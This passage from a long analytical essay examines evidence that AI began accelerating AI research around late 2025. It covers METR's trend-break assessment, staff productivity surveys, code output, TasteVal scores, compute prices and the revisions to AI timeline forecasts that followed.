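The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. The test text is all OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. If the company began to train its base models on more code like this, they would improve more at predicting the test text than at predicting text in general, and the curve would exaggerate their progress. Anthropic's loss seems to bend a little too, on different text, so an artefact is unlikely to fully explain the shape of OpenAI's curve.

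The AECI has different weaknesses. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. dprkay points out that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and companies train models in response to benchmarks, so an index may follow a straight line for reasons unrelated to the research process.

Progress on even an accurate benchmark could speed up without any change in research. Todd mentions that a model that learns general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, might suddenly be able to do much longer tasks. Someone who replied to Todd's post doubts this, arguing that a junior programmer who can finish a several-week project alone is not automatically ready to run one that lasts years.

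### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about the next few models, and companies already hold most of the data that would test them sooner.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up the research | The pace rises further as AI's contribution grows | Efficiency gains at fixed compute, and the dates when staff first used each model |
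| Anthropic scaled up reasoning training late | The pace holds, then slows once reinforcement learning's share of compute stops rising | Compute spent on reinforcement learning for each model |
| OpenAI cleared a backlog | Loss falls more slowly, at perhaps 0.05 a year | Training compute for each model, and the date of each improvement in method |
| One unusually large model | Later models improve at the old pace | Size and training compute of each model |
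| Measurement error | The break shrinks or disappears on other tests | Loss per character on several new texts, and old models retested on new tasks |

More than one of these explanations could be right. The one in the first row is the hardest to test, because AI assistance takes time to have an effect. Researchers have to learn to use a new model well, and then the models they build with its help take months to train. dprkay guesses that the effect on pretraining arrives three to six months later than the effect on post-training. On that reasoning, a speed-up in late 2025 came too early for Mythos to have caused it, though earlier models could have contributed.

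Hiring could help to explain a break in the trend only if growth in the number of capabilities researchers sped up. dprkay guesses that this number grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year, but steady growth at that rate would already be part of the old trend. Checking for a speedup requires headcount data, and METR saw Anthropic's, but the public has not.

### How long the confirmation took

METR dates the break to October 2025 and published its assessment on 5 November 2026, about 13 months later. AP (2026) reported the finding that day.

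In spring 2026, Todd reviewed the evidence and judged it too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point above the trend, and Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance and an unusual increase in training compute. Todd thought AI was making researchers more productive, but not by enough to account for Mythos. Todd planned to watch, among other signs, whether the next one or two major models would also be above the trend. Todd's conclusion was sensible given the public data, even though METR's later fit implies that the faster pace had begun about six months earlier.

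Anthropic's own assessments were also cautious. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it.

In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. Brinsa writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, where it put its central estimate just below 2 and said the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, says that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the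 company's early-warning threshold, which outsiders learned almost four months after the models existed.

The 13-month delay is close to the earlier delay formula's prediction. With 19 months of data before the break, a rise from about 15 to 29 points a year, six models a year and noise of 3 points, the median delay to a z-score of 3 is just under 12 months. The match is partly luck, because the number of models and the noise level are assumptions, and METR used interviews and other internal evidence as well as a trend line. But it suggests that a change of this size normally takes about a year to detect, even when nobody hides anything.

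On METR's main fit, Anthropic's models gained about 31 points in those 13 months. At the old pace they would have gained about 17.

OpenAI's break took less time to become public, about nine months from February to November, and the delay had a different cause. Outsiders had no loss data to check for a break until the company published its record. Once it did, METR published a fitted line within days. It will take longer to establish whether the break lasts, because a backlog and a lasting change in slope would look alike for the first few models.

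Whether either break is confirmed also depends on how much evidence is required. METR's main interval for the AECI, 1.5 to 2.8, excludes an unchanged pace, but an alternative assumption that fits the data about as well may give a ratio as low as 1.1. People who initially expected little acceleration could reasonably want more evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. Without the unreleased models' scores, someone who thought Mythos was a single jump could still have defended that view in November.

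## What evidence besides the trend line could reveal an acceleration sooner?

When AI makes researchers more productive, they first run more experiments. A few of those experiments lead to better methods, and the next model then takes months to train before anyone can test it and add a point to the trend line. A forecaster who tracks researchers' daily work, such as how many experiments they run, can detect an acceleration without much of this delay.

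The change is also larger at the start of the chain. In the research production function from earlier, with labour and compute weighted equally, doubling effective labour speeds up algorithmic progress by only 41%. If an index that had been gaining 15 points a year depended on algorithms alone, confirming the speedup would take about a year by the delay formula, while a perfect measure of effective labour would show the doubling on the first day.

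Nobody has a measure that would reveal an acceleration sooner than the trend line. People can count lines of code, experiments and hours saved, but all of these can multiply without research getting faster, for example if experiments still have to wait for chips.

### Staff surveys

The simplest method is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. According to Todd, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March poll of 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, the productivity multiple reported in informal Slack polls had reached 12.

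People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an early-2025 experiment that Kwa recounts, METR randomly decided which tasks software developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they were actually about 20% slower with it. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported speedup of 4x would really be a little under 3x. Part of the developers' error came from inexperience with AI, though, which is less of a problem at Anthropic.

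In a wider survey, METR (2026) asked how much AI raised the value of people's work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about results like the one above.

The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one straightforward reading of a fourfold gain, which is that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff instead did four hours of work in every hour. Someone who writes code four times faster but spends half the day on other things has gained less than that. METR reviewed Anthropic's February survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

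Surveys measure change more reliably than absolute levels. If the same people answer the same question every month and always exaggerate by half, the exaggeration cancels out of the trend. Anthropic's published figures come from different groups answering different questions, so the rise from 2 to 12 is only a rough guide to the actual change.

Records of AI use don't depend on people's memory. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with a coding agent, had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken without the agent, and compared that with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. But the method covers only tasks that people gave to the agent, including some they would never have done by hand, so the estimates work better as an upper limit.

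### Code merged per person

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer added to the company's codebase was flat from 2021 to 2024. It then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Suppose researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, and AI does nothing for the rest of their work. In the simplest model,

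U = M^β

where M is the increase in code and U is the researcher uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83.

This model assumes a particular value, 1, for the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work. Surprisingly, the value hardly matters:

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
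| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is of little use without other work, researchers shift their time to that other work, and only a very large speed-up can explain why they still produce so much code. If code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up can explain the same output. The two effects nearly cancel when M is close to 7.4 (e²).

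The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median answer from people he asked. The uplift is 1.9 with β at 0.3 and 4.3 with β at 0.7.

Each line of code may also be worth less than it used to be. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, Kwa's more detailed model gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for code they would never have written themselves. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the work was presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

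Kwa's central estimate was an uplift of 2.5 from coding agents alone. Under a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, that implies AI was speeding up research about 1.7-fold. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled and that about 80% of the increase was due to AI, which implies almost the same factor. Both estimates are too rough to expect such a close match, but Kwa published in July, almost four months before METR's assessment, and used a publicly available figure.

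### Research skill

More code won't help much if researchers choose the wrong experiments. TasteVal, the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, is meant to measure how well a model chooses experiments, separately from its coding skill. The model describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent carries it out on a single chip, and the model reads the results and decides what to try next. Each run allows 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to direct the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each of the eight tasks as the baseline.

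The score is a ratio of compute. A model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 scores 2, and using it has the same effect as doubling the compute for experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best score doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since.

The quality of the models' final results showed no such break and doubled about every 15 months throughout. The compute ratio can jump without a similar jump in quality if progress within a run flattens out. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 10 hours and spends another 30 on the last 5%. A model that ends at 95% has a compute ratio of 0.25, because it took 40 hours to do what the expert did in 10. A model that ends at 100% has a ratio of 1, which is four times as high, although its result is only about 5% better.

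The tasks also suit AI because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' ratios fell by roughly half. None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, although none of the human experts' submissions did either. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. However, a run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human run, so the models might do better with a larger budget.

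TasteVal's results came out ten months after the December break, too late to give early warning. It could give early warning of the next break, because testing a new model six times on each of the eight tasks costs less than $14,000, at $282 a run, and no run lasts more than five days.

### Delegated research inside the laboratories

AI companies can see how much of their research they hand to AI, and they publish some of that data. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-fold speed-up. On the most open-ended coding work, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, though another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded.

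Anthropic also looked for signs of better judgement in its models. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos did so 64% of the time. Each figure has a sampling error of about 8 points either way. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the percentages don't show that Mythos has better judgement than its users.

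OpenAI's public evidence is more limited. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol started and monitored the training of a small model that helps a larger one produce text faster, and that the improvements raised efficiency by more than 15%.

A large gain on one component can produce only a small gain overall. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one important calculation in training Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training by 1%. Companies also choose which successes to announce. To estimate the total effect, a forecaster would also need to know about the failures and what share of all research work AI did each month.

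### Discoveries outside the laboratories

If AI speeds up research in general, other fields should be making discoveries faster. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected public records of discoveries and looked for changes in slope around January.

They found a sharp increase in disclosed software vulnerabilities. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. The number of more serious vulnerabilities generally rose less, as did the number that attackers are known to have exploited.

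In mathematics, the number of combinatorics preprints per month almost doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important results. AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists, and Cunningham and Rush considered this weak evidence of an acceleration.

Seven records of algorithmic optimisation, including chess software, data compression and the NanoGPT training competition, show no clear acceleration. Algorithmic optimisation is the closest public equivalent to the work that makes AI models more efficient, so this result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is already speeding up that work. Secrecy may explain part of it. A company that finds a better training method has good reason to keep it secret, whereas people who find a vulnerability usually report it so that someone can fix it.

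Another possible explanation is that more money went into the search. Anthropic promised up to $100 million worth of Mythos use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. A count of discoveries can rise because people search more, even if each hour of searching finds no more than before.

### The price of compute

Chip rental prices are public and change daily. Todd argues that they should rise if AI workers become valuable faster than companies can build chips. An H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour in spring 2026 and could run roughly ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If each could replace an office worker who earns $50 an hour, the chip would produce $500 of work an hour, and companies would bid up the rent.

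Compute prices normally fall about 30% a year, but they rose 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. At the usual rate they would have fallen about 11% in that time, so they ended up about 46% higher than if the usual decline had continued.

A rise in chip prices shows up quickly, but its cause is hard to determine. Ordinary customers using coding agents compete for the same chips as labs doing research, and a shortage of new chips would raise prices even if AI stopped improving. Todd treated the rise as something to keep watching.

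### Working backwards from a doubling

Cotra works backward, asking how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, any acceleration has to come from algorithms. Let c be the old growth rate of training compute divided by the old growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the overall rate of progress then requires efficiency to grow 2 + c times as fast as before, which is 2.5 times if c is 0.5 and 3 times if c is 1. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.

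Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute is unchanged, a 2- to 3-fold increase in algorithmic progress requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra's measure of uplift is demanding, since a value of 10 means that researchers work as if they had ten working days for every actual day, which is worth more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues.

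Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift is now about 10, close to the 12 that staff report.

Outsiders' estimates in the spring were far lower. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the uplift at about 1.6, and the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, had a similar figure. The table applies Cotra's argument forwards, starting from each estimate and ignoring the extra difficulty of later ideas.

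| Researcher uplift | Overall pace if c = 0.5 | Overall pace if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (Greenblatt, spring) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2.5 (Kwa, July) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 (Anthropic poll, March) | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 12 (Slack polls, October) | 2.6 | 2.2 |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the uplift, not the arithmetic. The estimates come from different months, and models improved between them, but Greenblatt's 1.6 and Cotra's 10 can both be right only if the uplift grew sixfold in about half a year.

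Cotra's result depends on three assumptions, the most important of which is the doubling. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3, and an uplift of about 2.5 would explain that.

The second is the equal weight on labour and compute. If efficiency has to grow 2.5 times as fast, the required uplift is 6.25 with equal weights, but 3.7 if labour has a weight of 0.7 and 21 if it has a weight of 0.3.

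The third is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose efficiency used to double every year and now grows 2.5 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard. The required uplift starts at 6.25 and reaches about 10 after three months and 50 after a year. If AI had been driving the faster pace for the whole year since October 2025, even the staff's own estimate of 12 would be far too low. Either AI became the main cause only recently, as METR thinks, or ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than assumed here.

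The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the 10 depends on an uncertain slope and the 12 comes from emoji votes.

### Acting before the proof arrives

Anthropic's policy threshold of doubled progress is about 30 points a year on the company's own index, and the rate since October 2025 is about 29. Given the width of METR's interval, the chance that the rate of progress has more than doubled is close to even, and one or two new models could push the estimate past the threshold. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

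The rule also counts only the speed-up that comes from AI. Kwa calculates that if compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, AI research would be about five times as fast when AI's contribution reached a factor of 2.

A company or government can't avoid this uncertainty, but it can decide how much certainty to require. Suppose a false alarm costs F, such as a few months of unnecessary delay, and failing to act on a real acceleration costs M. Acting is the better choice if the probability p of a real acceleration satisfies

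p > F/(F + M)

If missing an acceleration is five times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to respond once the probability of an acceleration reaches 17%. Waiting until it reaches 95% makes sense only if a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss.

Early indicators can change p, the probability that progress has accelerated, well before a trend test does. Suppose p is 20%, and an indicator rises in 80% of real accelerations and 30% of the time otherwise. If it rises, p increases to 40%. If a second, independent indicator with the same rates also rises, p increases to 64%. Staff surveys and code counts are far from independent, because both respond to better coding agents. TasteVal and chip prices would add more independent evidence.

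Someone who acts whenever p passes 17% will usually be wrong, and after several false alarms people may stop responding. The first steps should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, and restrictions on training should wait for stronger evidence. One such first step is an outside assessment like METR's, which began in August and took 11 weeks. If it had started in mid-April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos and staff reported a fourfold gain, METR could have reported in early July, four months sooner, though with evidence from fewer models.

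## How do current AI forecasts allow for a break?

Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to assume that something will stay the same. Some forecasters hold the slope of a trend constant. Others let AI labour change the slope but hold the parameters of the research process constant. A few have asked panels of people how likely a break is.

### A constant slope

A forecaster who assumes a constant slope still has to choose the slope. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizons at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over two years, the horizon would grow 11-fold at a doubling time of 210 days and 42-fold at 135 days.

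This method has recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Todd's own March 2025 figures, which assumed a "continuation of trend" to the end of 2026, were too low. AI experts also underestimated progress, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, did so even more. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

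### Constant research parameters

Thomas Kwa's model of automated research, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has only eight parameters. It is close to the research production function from earlier, but with L/(1 − f) in place of human labour L, where f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated:

g_A = A^(−β) · (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ

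f = σ(v·(ln(A·C) − ln E))

The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly progress responds to labour and compute. E is the effective compute at which AI has automated half of the tasks, v sets how quickly automation spreads from there, and σ is the S-shaped function from the benchmark formula.

People do only the tasks that AI can't. When AI does half of all tasks, the same staff have twice as much time for each remaining task, so their labour counts double. When AI does 99%, their labour counts a hundredfold. Better algorithms increase the share of tasks AI can do, which raises effective labour, which produces better algorithms.

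Kwa starts with efficiency growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 2.7 to 7.5 years, depending on v. In the full simulations, the median date for 99% automation is in 2032. The result is most sensitive to v and to β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Kwa calls the parameter ranges "basically educated guesses". He also thinks a test on data from before 2026 is probably impossible, because AI did so little of the research before 2025. Sargent's two equations also couldn't be tested on data from before the break.

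One early check was consistent with the simulation. Kwa's July estimate of researcher uplift, 2.5, corresponds to f = 0.6, and a simulation that began 2026 at f = 0.5, the top of his range, would have reached roughly 0.58 to 0.70 by then.

Kwa was simplifying the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project released it in December 2025. It treats coding and research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as separate abilities. Two of its milestones matter here:

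- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is one that the company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

The original version extrapolated METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. That made the forecast depend heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. According to Kwa, changing this one parameter could move the Automated Coder's forecast arrival from 2028 to 2049.

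In August 2026, the group added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, illustrate the second with a calculation. They assume that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that comes from AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, would move the date to November 2027. If the doubling time is 5 months but the uplift in August was 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030.

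All three methods gave similar dates, but the forecasters' overall views still differed widely.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Both models allow for a break in the trend, because AI labour can steepen it, but not for a break in the research process itself. The forecasters draw new values of β and the other parameters for each simulation and hold them fixed until it ends. The spread of results therefore reflects uncertainty about the parameters' values, not the chance that they will change once AI does the research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relaxes this assumption a little by making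 the returns to research fall as software approaches its physical limits.

### A probability from a panel

A panel can estimate the probability of a break without agreeing on what would cause it. In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029.

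Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period ending before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The acceleration could begin partway through the period, since one year at the old pace and one at five times that pace also add up to six years of growth at the old pace.

| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
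|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition brought the two groups' forecasts close together, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed theirs. Both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected this to happen by 2027. Experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

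The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but a gap remained.

The medians could easily shift, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also saw signs that people had interpreted the questions differently. The outcome will provide little evidence about which group was better calibrated, because their forecasts were close. The superforecasters gave a 92% chance of no acceleration, and the experts gave 80%.

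### The revision of November 2026

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between December and April. By August it was November 2027. The group's December model had moved the forecast in the other direction, putting full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, mostly because it treated AI's contribution to research differently.

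On 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect an SAR in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. METR's report was their biggest reason for the revision.

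They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and that METR would report a figure that high half the time if this were true. If METR would also report such a figure 10% of the time when the true speed-up was smaller, the report raises the forecaster's probability to only 17%. If METR would make that mistake just 1% of the time, the probability rises to 68%. How far to revise the forecast therefore depends on how much one trusts METR's estimate, which METR itself hedged.

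Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning the new evidence into a date.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste improves at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Share of tasks automated at Anthropic keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
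| Staff-reported labour uplift grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The first method forecasts from the few simulations that matched the observed speed-up, but it keeps the model structure and parameter ranges that made that speed-up look very unlikely. The group looked for the reason its model had missed the speed-up but reached no strong conclusion. If the structure is at fault, the matching simulations may be a poor guide to future progress.

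The other methods extend recent trends. They are useful because they give dates in 2027 or 2028 without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further. But they rely heavily on data from one company over about a year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent forecasts would be.

A short window matters most when a forecaster extrapolates an acceleration. The group also ran its model assuming that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May, which made the dates later. If the excess over the old pace keeps growing exponentially at the rate implied by its rise from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November, it doubles every 3.3 months, and progress reaches ten times its old pace in November 2027. If the true figure for May was 1.4 rather than 1.2, the excess doubles every 7.4 months, and progress reaches that pace 15 months later, in early 2029.

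Cotra calls her own version of this calculation naive. It implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

The group was right to shorten its timelines, since it had given the new data a low probability and the data pointed to faster progress, but the precise dates are another extrapolation from a short window. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar view. He puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting, but that many of these revisions were overdue because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months.

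In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the report strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute.

The group's own record also makes the 1.7 harder to interpret. In *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. Yet a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 would come five months earlier than in the scenario. Either AI speeds up research at a lower level of ability than the scenario assumed, or 1.7 is too high.

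### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what they implied. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could speed up overall progress 1.24-fold. Such growth is likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips.

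Even if AI also caused the extra compute, this part of the acceleration would fade, because a company can't keep raising the share of its compute that goes to experiments.

Tadepalli also doubts the staff surveys. He had earlier used a sevenfold labour uplift to explain METR's result, but calculated that, with an uplift that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. His figures fit a rule in which output grows with the square root of headcount, so a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many people. When OpenAI asked its staff about a similar trade-off, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount to keep the newest models rather than return to GPT-5.2. Under the same rule, this implies an uplift of only about 1.3-fold, but that excludes any help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total uplift must be larger.

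Another of his objections is about what happens after an SAR. Forecasters with long timelines often expect AI to be held up by a lack of data from outside AI research, such as experience of other kinds of work, and evidence that AI speeds up research at Anthropic isn't relevant to whether they are right.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam (2026) criticizes forecasts based on time horizons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. He estimated time horizons at an 80% success rate from the same models' ECI scores, and his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

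The extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. That was 133 times his central estimate of OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate of Google's (about 9 minutes).

Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. METR's *Notes* summarise a test in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic checks.

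A constant gap would delay the forecast dates without changing the slope. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, a 33-fold gap is about 5 doublings, or 1.8 years. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations from June to October, and a widening gap would mean the slope is wrong too. That finding covers only four months, an even shorter window than the one behind the November revision.

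Naam lists three replies from critics: the ECI may be a poor way to estimate time horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could greatly distort a horizon measured at an 80% success rate. If 20% of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 80%, and its measured horizon would be almost no guide to its ability. Whether Anthropic is far ahead is hard to check because the company has not published comparable data, which Naam criticises.

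The criticism weakens straight-line extrapolations of time horizons, and *AI 2027*, more than it weakens the November revision. By August the AI Futures Project already preferred coding uplift to time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. But if AI is this unreliable on ordinary research work, a large uplift is also harder to believe.

### Signs that a constant has changed

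Each approach can be wrong about what it holds fixed, and each has its own warning sign.

| Approach | Held constant | Sign of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extrapolation | Slope | New models miss a line fitted before their release, in the same direction and by growing amounts |
| Coding-uplift extrapolation | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Measured uplift in February 2027 is far from 3.3, the value Kokotajlo's medians imply |
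| AI Futures and Kwa models | Returns to labour and compute, and how fast ideas get harder to find | Efficiency grows faster or slower than measured labour and compute can explain |
| Expert panel | The probability of a break, given the evidence named in the question | AI outperforms people on month-long projects, and a new survey gives answers far from 20.5% and 18% |

The third sign may already be visible. In Kwa's formula, multiplying labour by 2.5 speeds up efficiency growth by a factor of 2.5^α. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require an α of 0.58, but Kwa's range only goes up to 0.35. The 2.5 and 1.7 estimates are several months apart, so uplift may have grown between them. With α at 0.35, uplift would have to be about 4.5 to produce the 1.7-fold speed-up. Extra compute for experiments would also explain the difference without a change in α, but only the companies know how much they used.
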